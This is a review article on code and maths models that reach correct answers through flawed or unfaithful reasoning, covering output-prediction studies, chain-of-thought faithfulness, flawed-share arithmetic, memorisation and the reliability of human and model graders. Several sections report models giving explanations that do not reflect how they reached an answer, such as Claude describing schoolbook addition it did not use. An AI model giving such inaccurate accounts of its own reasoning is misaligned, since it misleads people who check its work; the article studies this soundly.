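# Right Answers from Flawed Reasoning in Code Models, and What This Means for Relying on Them in Critical Software

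## Correct answers, sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which usually includes program code. During training, the model develops ways of predicting that nobody designed and that its developers mostly cannot interpret. It answers a question by predicting one word, adding that word to the text, and repeating this until the answer is complete.

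Models often do better on logic and mathematics when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began in 2022 as a trick of prompting, and since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" to produce such steps by default. The steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer, so they can change the answer. They also read like a record of how the model got there. Sometimes the answer is right and the record is wrong. (Text that a model writes after its answer is an explanation, which is a different thing, as the example below shows.)

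Output prediction is a convenient task for studying right answers from flawed reasoning in code models. The model receives a short program and an input, and must state what the program returns without running it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, chose the task because a machine can check the answer and because success tends to go with understanding the code. Their prompt also asked each model to explain its prediction.

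One of their programs, isAcronym, tests whether a string s is the acronym of a list of words. In its shortest version it looks like this:

```
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

The program joins the first letter of each word and compares the result with s. For the words 'an' and 'apple', the result is 'aa', so the program returns False if s is 'a'.

Mistral, a small open model, and CodeGemma, another small model, both correctly predicted False, but neither model's explanation supports its prediction. Mistral's explanation was that the first letter of 'apple' is not 'a', and CodeGemma's was that the words begin with 'a' "but" the string begins with 'a'. Mistral's reply also put the answer before the explanation. Because a model writes from left to right, the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

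Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about why. That approach does no harm for isAcronym, because anyone can run the program to check the answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the same magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust a model, including when the result is hard to verify. A programmer who read Mistral's explanation while hunting for a bug would look at how the program handles the word 'apple' and find nothing there.

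### Four properties that come apart

An answer is correct if it matches what the program returns or the answer key, regardless of the written reasoning.

Reasoning is sound if each written step is correct and the steps together lead to the answer. For code, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska ask for a correct account of the control flow (which lines run, and in what order) and the data flow (which values the variables take). Their example function, minPossibleSum, starts with the set {1}, adds numbers until the set has n members, and returns the sum. If n = 1, the set already has enough members, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. SemCoder, a model trained to narrate program execution, described this correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that the loop runs once and adds 2, and so answered 3. Flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, as it did here, and such cases are easy to catch.

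Whether reasoning counts as flawed depends on how serious its errors are. SemCoder's reply began with a wrong summary of the purpose of minPossibleSum but then traced the run correctly. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska counted it as sound, which seems right, because the trace doesn't depend on the summary. Their judgment of a reply by a third model, GraniteCode, is harder to defend. GraniteCode first predicted True for isAcronym. A follow-up prompt marked this as incorrect, which gives away the answer to a yes/no question. GraniteCode then switched to False, giving as its reason that the first letters of 'an' and 'apple' are 'an', when they are 'aa'. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this reply as sound too, although by their own definition the data flow is wrong at the step that decides the answer.

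The number of flawed-but-correct answers can depend heavily on how serious an error must be to count. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 chains of thought that contained an error but ended in a correct answer. In eight of them, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that did not undermine the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer, so counting any error here gives a total twelve times as high as counting only errors that break the derivation. The stricter definition is the useful one for deciding whether to rely on an answer, so from here on, a flawed-but-correct answer is a correct answer whose written reasoning contains an error or gap that breaks the derivation.

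Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and treats a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case.

A model can give sound reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the result, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got there, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. Every step of that description is correct and leads to 95, but the model did not find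 95 that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

Anthropic also found an example of faithful chain of thought. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its text included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers could see that step represented inside the network. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Still, it provides direct evidence of the model's internal computation, which the text alone cannot.

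Reasoning can also be faithful but flawed. Qwen2.5-Coder's reasoning chain for minPossibleSum may be an example. The loop condition was 1 < 1, but the model wrote that the loop would run, and its answer, 3, follows from that mistake. If the written steps produced the answer, the chain accurately records a wrong derivation, and a reader can find the line where it goes wrong. Nobody examined the model's internals to check whether the steps did produce the answer.

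Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more demanding definition of a faithful chain, with four conditions:

- causal relevance: a step that could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer should not be there;
- causal dependence: the answer has to depend on the steps;
- completeness: the steps disclose every factor that was critical to the answer;
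- soundness: the steps meet ordinary standards of correct reasoning.

They write that soundness is not strictly required for faithfulness, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call the conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. For work on code, it seems better to leave soundness out of the definition. Someone debugging a model's answer most wants a faithful record of the model's mistake. A definition that calls such a record unfaithful doesn't distinguish it, and Qwen2.5-Coder's case may be an example, from an invented justification.

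Some chains of reasoning are both unsound and unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, which is wrong, but a few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the correct perimeter, 30. Using the 16 would have given 33. The chain is unsound because it includes the 16, and unfaithful because the 16 played no part in the answer and the source of the 13 is never explained.

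Mistral's flawed explanation about 'apple' may be faithful or unfaithful. It is faithful if the model really represented the first letter of 'apple' wrongly and answered False for that reason. It is unfaithful if the model guessed False, or answered False because one letter is too short for two words, and then produced a different reason. The text would be the same in either case, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings or run experiments, such as altering the written steps of a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes.

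The last property is stability under rewording, which means that the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased without changing its meaning. For programs, the rewording is a semantics-preserving mutation, which changes a program's text but not its behaviour. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed the variable arr in minPossibleSum to the meaningless eAJMfVcq, and SemCoder, which had been right for sound reasons on the original, then gave a wrong output. So one sound derivation doesn't guarantee that the next will be sound. Stability alone also proves little, because a model that answered False to every yes/no question would be perfectly stable.

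### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

It is natural to assume that if every step is correct, the answer will be. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, built a test on which this assumption fails. Their Novel Operator Test uses logical operators, which take two values that are each True or False and return one. Some are familiar, like AND. Others have invented names, and the prompt defines them with a table. Three of the nine operators are enough to show the idea:

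| A | B | AND | DREM | ZENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | False |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| False | True | False | False | True |
| False | False | False | True | False |

ZENT is the ordinary "exclusive or" under a new name, used to check whether an unfamiliar name alone confuses a model. Each problem gives values for the variables and asks for the result of a chain such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. A problem's depth is its number of operations, which is three in this example. If A and C are True and B and D are False, the successive results are True, False and False. Rao and colleagues tested five models at depths of up to ten, with 50 problems for each operator at each depth.

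Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, got 31 of its 450 problems at depth 7 wrong. In all 31, the chain of thought was correct through seven steps and ended on True, but the model then answered False. A separate run produced 34 more errors at that depth, and a program that checked those chains found the same pattern in every one. In chains that mixed different operators, 17 of Claude Sonnet 4's 19 errors were also of this kind. Rao and colleagues put the first 31 chains into new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right value for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30.

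The effect is narrow, however. By depth 8 Claude Sonnet 4 had recovered to 97.5% or better, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, stayed at 98% or above from depth 6 to depth 10. Claude Sonnet 4 made 34 errors on the 300 problems in the separate run, but none when the prompt made it write out each table lookup. Rao and colleagues guess that at about seven steps the chain first becomes too long for the model to extract its answer reliably. That alone would not explain the recovery at eight, where they suppose the model becomes more cautious. These tests all used two-valued logic, and whether the same thing happens in richer domains is an open question.

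Rao and colleagues call these chains "faithful and correct". They are correct, but it is hard to see how they could be faithful under the definition above, because a chain that ends on True cannot be what made the model answer False. Something else did, probably a bias towards False at the end of a long chain, since all the errors went from True to False.

In a second case, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers over eight further rounds. Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue lies. When the user wrote "Are you sure?", the model's chain of thought worked through the options and concluded C again, but the model then answered D. When Qwen3-32B first switched away from a correct answer on a general-knowledge question, its chain still concluded the correct option 50.7% of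 the time. With the separate reasoning text turned off, the figure was 12.8%. Li and colleagues recorded which option each chain concluded but did not grade its steps, so their figures show a mismatch between conclusion and answer but do not measure whether the reasoning was sound.

Both studies matter for anyone who checks a model by reading its chain of thought, because a reader who approves every step but skips the last line can approve a wrong answer.

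### The flawed share

Most of the evidence concerns the flawed share, which is the number of flawed-but-correct answers divided by the number of correct answers. It ranged from 0.2% to 55% across the nine models that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested. A small calculation shows why it can vary so much.

Let s be the chance that a model produces a sound derivation, and assume for now that a sound derivation always gives the right answer. Let g be the chance that a flawed derivation hits the right answer anyway. Flawed derivations occur with chance 1 − s, so flawed-but-correct answers occur with chance (1 − s)g. Correct answers of both kinds together occur with chance s + (1 − s)g. Dividing one by the other:

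flawed share = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

| s (sound derivation) | g (flawed derivation hits) | Accuracy | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 70% | 43% |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 41% | 3% |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 99% | 49% |

The top two rows describe a model that reasons equally well in both. In the first row, the questions are yes/no, so when the model's reasoning fails, it still answers correctly half the time by chance. In the second, the questions have many possible answers, and this happens only one time in fifty. The flawed share falls from 43% to 3% even though the reasoning is no better. Easily guessed answers inflate the share, so a figure from a test full of True/False outputs is a poor guide to results on a test that asks for long lists or large numbers. This is also why a mistake stays hidden in isAcronym but shows up in minPossibleSum. A wrong account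 of the loop gives 3 where the answer is 1, while a wrong account of 'apple' can still give the right answer because the only options are True and False.

The value of g can be higher than the chance of a blind guess if a model uses a wrong rule that resembles the right one. At depth 2 of the Novel Operator Test, Claude Sonnet 4 got 14 of 50 DREM problems wrong, and all 14 wrong answers were what AND would have given. A model that always used AND in place of DREM would be right on five of the eight possible inputs at that depth. Its g would be 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, and with s at 0.40 the flawed share would be 48%.

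Some published figures measure something close to g and can be mistaken for the flawed share. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares each reasoning step with a text given to the model, reports that 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reach the correct answer. Here "unfaithful" means untrue to the given text, and the faulty chains include those that correct themselves along the way. The 49.5% is a share of faulty chains, whereas the flawed share is a share of correct answers. With g near one half, the flawed share could be 43% or 1%, depending on s.

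The third row of the table is about strong models. At g = 0.5, flawed reasoning leads on average to as many correct answers as wrong ones, so a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a flawed share of about 1%. High accuracy therefore limits the flawed share, and this arithmetic alone must account for some of the difference between small models and the strongest recent ones.

The cap holds only when flawed derivations often give wrong answers. It fails in the fourth row, where the model reasons soundly half the time but its flawed derivations still nearly always reach the right answer. Memorisation could produce this, because a model that has met a question in training can recall the answer and attach any steps to it. Accuracy is then 99% with a flawed share of 49%, and only someone who reads the steps would discover the flaws.

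The assumption that sound derivations always reach the right answer is also slightly wrong, as the Novel Operator Test shows. If 7% of sound derivations ended in a wrong answer, which is about Claude Sonnet 4's error rate at depth 7, the 43% in the first row would become 45%, a small change compared with the effect of g.

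## Mathematics: grading the working behind correct answers

Most mathematical benchmarks come with an answer key, so a program can mark a model's final answer without checking the working. Measuring how often correct answers come from flawed working requires grading the working too. Researchers have done this since 2022, at first by hand and later also with other language models. They usually call a correct answer with flawed working a "false positive".

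Google's Minerva (2022) was a general language model with extra training on mathematical web pages and research papers. Its developers tested it on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 20 problems per level. The share of solutions with flawed reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average was 8%, weighted by how often the model was right at each level. The percentages for individual levels all fit counts out of 20, so the 30% is probably six solutions. With such a small sample, the true share at level 5 could plausibly be between 12% and 54%.

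### Why more attempts raise the flawed share

Minerva's developers also let the model attempt each problem 256 times. At least one attempt reached the right answer on 84.5% of problems, a score known as pass@256. Taking the most common answer to each problem gave a much lower 43.4%. The developers then read solutions to problems where the most common answer was wrong and only one attempt reached the right answer. They estimated that 30% of these solutions were flawed, and that pass@256 would still be above 68% without the flawed ones.

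Extra attempts change which problems count as solved, without making the model's reasoning worse. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. On 50 of them, the model finds a sound solution 80% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. On the other 50, it never finds a sound solution but still gets the right answer 1% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Solved soundly | Solved only by a flawed solution | Flawed share |
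|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 256 | 50 | 46 | 48% |

A model with a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by accident has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). If one right answer is enough, nearly all the problems that the model cannot do will therefore count as solved. A majority vote excludes most of them, because a right answer that appears two or three times in 256 attempts loses to any wrong answer that appears more often.

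*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better way of choosing among many attempts would remove the flawed ones. The six open models were three of Meta's general-purpose Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion. The problems were 100 from MATH, 90 from the AIME (a US competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark. In some runs, a model wrote up to 256 solutions and a second model, trained to score solutions, chose among them. In others, the scoring model guided the search one step at a time.

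Human annotators then read the solutions with correct answers. They marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, made a logical error, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but they could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. More attempts generally produced more correct answers and more sound solutions, but the gap between the two remained at every number of attempts. The share of flawed solutions was again much higher with Pass@N, the score for N attempts, than with picking one solution by its score.

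Wang and colleagues chart the share of correct answers that had flawed working. For the largest Qwen model, this share rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, as it had for Minerva. On the AIME, the Llama models had much higher shares than the Qwen models. Even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than the Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. So training on mathematics can matter more than size. Wang and colleagues note as a limitation that none of the six models writes the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce.

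### A flawed share that stopped falling

Annotators can read a few hundred solutions, but not hundreds of thousands. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces an automatic grader, ReasonEval, trained on about 800,000 labels that people gave to single steps in GPT-4's solutions. ReasonEval estimates the probability that each step is valid. A solution's score is the lowest of these probabilities, and a solution with a right answer counts as flawed if it scores below 0.25.

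Xia and colleagues ran it on ten models, with 100 solutions to each MATH problem. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B-PRM800K | 7.4% | 40.6% |
| Abel 7B-001 | 12.4% | 31.8% |
| WizardMath 70B | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| Abel 70B | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Abel 7B-002 | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| WizardMath 7B-V1.1 | 31.0% | 16.7% |

As accuracy rises, the share of correct answers with flawed working falls to about 20% and then stays there. Xia and colleagues conclude that there is a bottleneck in the quality of reasoning steps.

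This may not apply to current models. The best model in the study got 31% of the problems right, and a plateau between 19% and 31% accuracy is weak evidence about models that get nearly everything right. The grader may also have produced part of the plateau. If ReasonEval wrongly flags one sound solution in ten, even a model that reasons perfectly would have about 10% of its solutions flagged. On a test of 159 solutions with right answers, 83 of which contained errors, ReasonEval had an F1 score of 79.6 out of 100, a measure that combines how many cases a grader catches with how many of its verdicts are right. People also read solutions from two of the models and found errors in 29.2% and 28.3%, close to ReasonEval's 29.8% and 31.3%. But Xia and colleagues had used those same readings to choose the 0.25 threshold, so the agreement is not an independent check. ReasonEval also looks for any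 incorrect step, including errors that don't break the derivation.

### How a wrong derivation reaches a right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted flawed solutions by type of error. They collected 680 solutions to 170 problems from MATH, the AIME and two other competition benchmarks. The solutions came from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after training that rewarded only correct final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four PhD students with a background in advanced mathematics revised them after reading the solutions.

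| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and claims a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right result appears with no valid derivation | 21 |
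| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes, say, that a triangle is equilateral, and it happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error has no effect on the answer | 15 |

One problem from their paper illustrates both a coincidence and an irrelevant error. A point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, and then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this, it is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. One round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and a second takes it back to (x, y). Six rounds therefore leave the point where it was, so it started at (−7, −1).

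Qwen3-4B worked backwards but treated each of the three moves in a round as a whole round, so it undid two rounds and counted them as six. Two rounds also return the point to where it started, so the answer was still correct. For most other processes, the same mistake would have given the wrong point.

A second version of the model, trained with a reward for its working, found the formula, noticed that two rounds cancel out and drew the right conclusion. It then checked the result round by round and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues count this as a false positive too, but it isn't one under the stricter definition from the previous section, because the derivation was complete before the model made this mistake.

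Some errors are harder to classify. One problem that Wang and colleagues discuss requires finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.847, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 3.31758. The model based its answer on this wrong value, though the whole-number part is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues counted the solution as flawed, even though their annotators were allowed to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

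When a solution leaves out the derivation, there is no faulty step to find. Llama-3.1-70B gave an extreme example on an AIME problem about pairs of subsets. Its solution has seven headings, including one for deriving a formula and one for simplifying it, but it never writes the formula down. It then gives the correct answer, 245.

Qwen3-4B did something similar when a problem asked for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation. It tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and both failed. It then wrote down f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, which is the right pair, checked it only for n = 1, and declared it the only solution. Mang and colleagues call the appearance of this pair a miracle step, but it could also be an ordinary third guess, since the functions in all three pairs are very simple.

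Mang and colleagues compare human and automatic verdicts on 403 right answers from the version trained only on final answers. People judged the working flawed in 152 of them, or 38%. Across both versions of the model, they judged it flawed for 14% of right answers on MATH, 41% on the AIME, 45% on the AMC (an easier US competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench. The definition of a flaw was broad, though. Irrelevant errors and unchecked preconditions make up 49 of the 131 cases in the table, and many of these would not break a derivation.

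### Whether the model remembered the answer

Mang and colleagues suspected that their model sometimes recalls answers from its training data, which could explain how it writes 245 after no calculation. To test this, they made Qwen3-4B give final answers with no working and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 different blind guesses would include the right one for about 6% of problems. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of flaw.

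So the model often has some access to the right answer without working, and more often where the derivation is missing. It is less clear that the model has memorized the answer. Mang and colleagues argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve without working, since even with working it gets fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones right in a single attempt. They also argue that the answers are too varied to guess, since those in OlympiadBench include expressions, functions and intervals, and the model did about as well there as on the other benchmarks.

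One of their own examples, however, suggests educated guessing. For a 2024 AIME problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506, 1518 and 808. These are close to a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter, three quarters and two fifths of 2024. Competition problems often use the year as a number, so a model listing simple fractions of 2024 could have included 809 without having seen the answer.

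Changing the numbers in a problem is a more direct test, because a remembered answer is then useless. Minerva's developers took 20 problems that their model had solved and changed either the numbers or the wording. The model did not do clearly better on the originals. This is evidence against memorisation in Minerva, but it is weak evidence about a 2025 model with different training data. Mang and colleagues describe the link between miracle steps and memory as a correlation. The table above has only 21 miracle steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% may come from a handful of problems.

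### Stronger models, and what graders call an error

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 problems to four stronger models, and people graded the results:

| Model (2025) | Right answers | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

Mang and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which every right answer from Qwen3-4B came with flawed working, so each of the 32 problems has at least one wrong route to the right answer. The table shows that strong models sometimes take such routes too, but not how often they do so on ordinary problems. The annotators also noted that o4-mini leaves out much of its working, which may have raised its flawed share.

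The graders were also strict. One problem asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the first rows, found that the sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit, and concluded without proof that the last digits repeat from there. The graders marked this as a flaw, though one more sentence would have completed the proof. The sum of row n is twice the sum of the previous row plus n − 2, so its last digit depends only on the last digit of the previous sum and the last digit of n. Both are the same at row 21 as at row 1, so the last digits repeat every 20 rows. Omitting this step is a much smaller fault than undoing two rounds instead of six, but both count once in the flawed share.

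For larger experiments, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Its verdicts matched human ones on 88% of 859 solutions with right answers. Of the solutions that Gemini passed as sound, people judged 98.1% to be sound too. Mang and colleagues cite this precision as evidence that Gemini wrongly flags very few solutions, but it doesn't measure that. Of the 388 solutions that Gemini flagged as flawed, people judged 93 to be sound, which is nearly one in four. By Gemini's verdicts, 45% of the solutions were flawed, compared with 35% by the human verdicts. The human verdicts are an imperfect standard, since the annotators could consult large language models while grading. Earlier graders did worse. Even GPT-4o performed poorly on the 453 solutions that Wang and colleagues used to test automatic detection.

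### Grading whole proofs

Some competitions ask for a proof instead of an answer. The question usually states what to prove, so nearly every attempt ends with the right last line, and the marks depend on the argument alone. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) points out that most mathematical tests check only the final answer, and that the full solutions may be incomplete or even false. One of the works it cites for this is *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by some of the same authors, which tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

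Models have improved greatly at writing proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A jury of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every one. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Gemini's score was officially certified.

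The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for running models on long tasks, gives results for five models on the 2026 IMO. The models' training had ended before the problems came out, so none could have memorised the solutions. A proof earned 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any essential step was unproved. A second frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Under this standard, Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while none of the 18 runs by weaker, "sub-frontier" models in two agent set-ups solved Problem 3. These are strong results, although AutoFyn's developers did the grading themselves.

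Official graders can be much harsher than automatic ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Yet the system's own checks had accepted all six proofs, and two separate evaluations by language models also gave credit for Problems 3 and 6.

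*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) suggests that a marking scheme can make a model grade a flawed proof too leniently. Human graders gave one broken proof 2 points. A model graded it 16 times without the official marking scheme and gave it 1.94 points on average, but with the scheme it gave 7 points every time. A marking scheme lists the parts of a correct proof, such as defining a graph or applying a certain theorem, and a wrong proof can contain all of them. The paper finds that smaller models tend to tick off the parts without checking whether they fit together. *QEDBENCH* (2026) likewise found that model graders were too lenient on university-level proofs and tended not to give zero to anything mathematically coherent.

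Gemini erred in the other direction when it graded for Mang and colleagues. This may be because it had a list of six kinds of error to look for, whereas a marking scheme tells the grader what to reward. Strict graders produce a higher measured flawed share than lenient ones, so shares from different graders are hard to compare.

The best available figure for a current model comes from Petrov and colleagues, who gave 382 hard competition problems to 15 models. The problems have final answers, but a solution passed only if the answer was right and every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of the problems, so even if all of its final answers were right, at most 6.6% of them could have had faulty reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which passed on 72.0%, that limit is 28%, which is too high to be very informative.

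The ceiling depends on the accuracy of the grader, the language model GPT-OSS-120B. On a sample of 200 solutions, it was right 93.5% of the time, so its error rate is about as large as the 6.6% ceiling itself. The result also depends on how the model writes. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, the typical model's pass rate fell by 10.9 percentage points, because the models skipped difficult steps or stated them without proof. Some gaps in a written solution therefore come from writing style, and the same model would have filled them if it had written more.

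## Predicting program output: experts read the explanations

Reasoning about a program's output leaves graders less room for disagreement than mathematical reasoning does. In mathematics, the argument is often new, and graders differ over how much a solution may leave out. A program determines which lines run and which values the variables take, so a grader who doubts a step can run the code and check. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used this to measure directly what share of correct predictions rest on flawed reasoning. They had experts read the explanation for every correct prediction that nine models made about 479 programs.

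The programs come from *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of programming contest problems. It gives each problem's release date so that others can test a model on problems newer than its training data. One of its tasks, output prediction, has 479 Python programs that solve only 85 problems, so many of them do the same job in slightly different ways. For instance, one version of isAcronym is a single line and another uses a loop.

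Each model received a function and an unfinished assertion, such as `assert numberOfPoints([[1, 3], [5, 8]]) == ???`. It had to fill in the output and explain its prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the model was told so and asked to try again, with a limit of five attempts in total and five minutes per program. Mistral and SemCoder had only one attempt, because they don't support follow-up messages.

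People with strong programming backgrounds then read the replies that predicted the output correctly. Three of them labeled each reply independently, without knowing which model had written it, and settled their disagreements afterwards. They labeled a reply sound if it explained the control flow and data flow correctly, and otherwise labeled it a guess based on flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how often the three labels differed, which would have shown how clear-cut these judgments were.

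### Flawed shares for nine models

The published results are percentages. The counts in this table follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Parameters | Correct (of 479) | Flawed but correct | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2 | 3 billion | 185 | 102 | 55.1% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 156 | 78 | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma | 7 billion | 159 | 71 | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode | 8 billion | 167 | 72 | 43.1% |
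| SemCoder | 7 billion | 230 | 37 | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 300 | 31 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 242 | 7 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | not public | 467 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Gemini-3 | not public | 479 | 1 | 0.2% |

Across all 479 programs, Llama3.2 gave a correct answer with flawed reasoning 21% of the time and a correct answer with sound reasoning 17% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 6% and 56%.

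The paper's abstract gives a range of "between 10% and 50%", which fits the older code models but not Qwen3-Coder, at 3.0%. An earlier version covered only six models and gave each program 90 seconds. It reported 60.9% for Llama3.2 and 12.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder, so the figures can change by a few points between versions.

The order of the top four models is also uncertain. Even if the 479 programs were unrelated, Llama3.2's true share could plausibly be between about 48% and 62%. The real uncertainty is larger because the programs cover only 85 problems. The gap between these four models and Qwen2.5-Coder is much too big to be due to chance.

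The formula from the first section applies directly to Mistral and SemCoder because each had only one attempt. If every wrong prediction came from flawed reasoning, then Mistral reasoned soundly on 78 programs (16%) and still predicted the right output on 78 of the other 401 (19%), while SemCoder reasoned soundly on 193 programs (40%) and still predicted the right output on 37 of the other 286 (13%). The gap between their flawed shares, 50% and 16%, comes mostly from how often each model reasoned soundly. If SemCoder's flawed reasoning had succeeded as often as Mistral's, its flawed share would still be about 22%.

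The same calculation makes Qwen3-Coder's result look odd. It failed on 237 programs and got only 7 right through flawed reasoning, a success rate of about 3%, even though it had up to five attempts and some of the questions were yes/no. Timeouts may explain this, since they also count as failures and a model of this size may have been slow on the single graphics card that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used. They don't separate timeouts from wrong answers, but if there were many timeouts, the 50.5% accuracy understates what the model can do.

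### The near-perfect results

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 each gave one flawed-but-correct answer. One case in almost 500 is about 0.2%, but the true share could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. The observed share is still far below those of the small models.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that these results may partly reflect the training data. LiveCodeBench has been public since 2024, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 came out at the end of 2025. Both models, and Qwen3-Coder, may have been trained on the programs. The two strongest models also did much worse on most of the rewritten versions of the same programs.

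At least one of the other six models, Qwen2.5-Coder, came out after the benchmark, although Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that all six came out before it. Qwen2.5-Coder's technical report dates from September 2024, six months after the first LiveCodeBench paper, and the model is the most accurate of the small ones. Even a model released before the benchmark could have trained on the contest problems, because they were public before Jain and colleagues collected them. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after the models' training cutoff or release. Their evidence comes from other tasks, such as writing the programs, but it suggests that both models had trained on older LeetCode problems.

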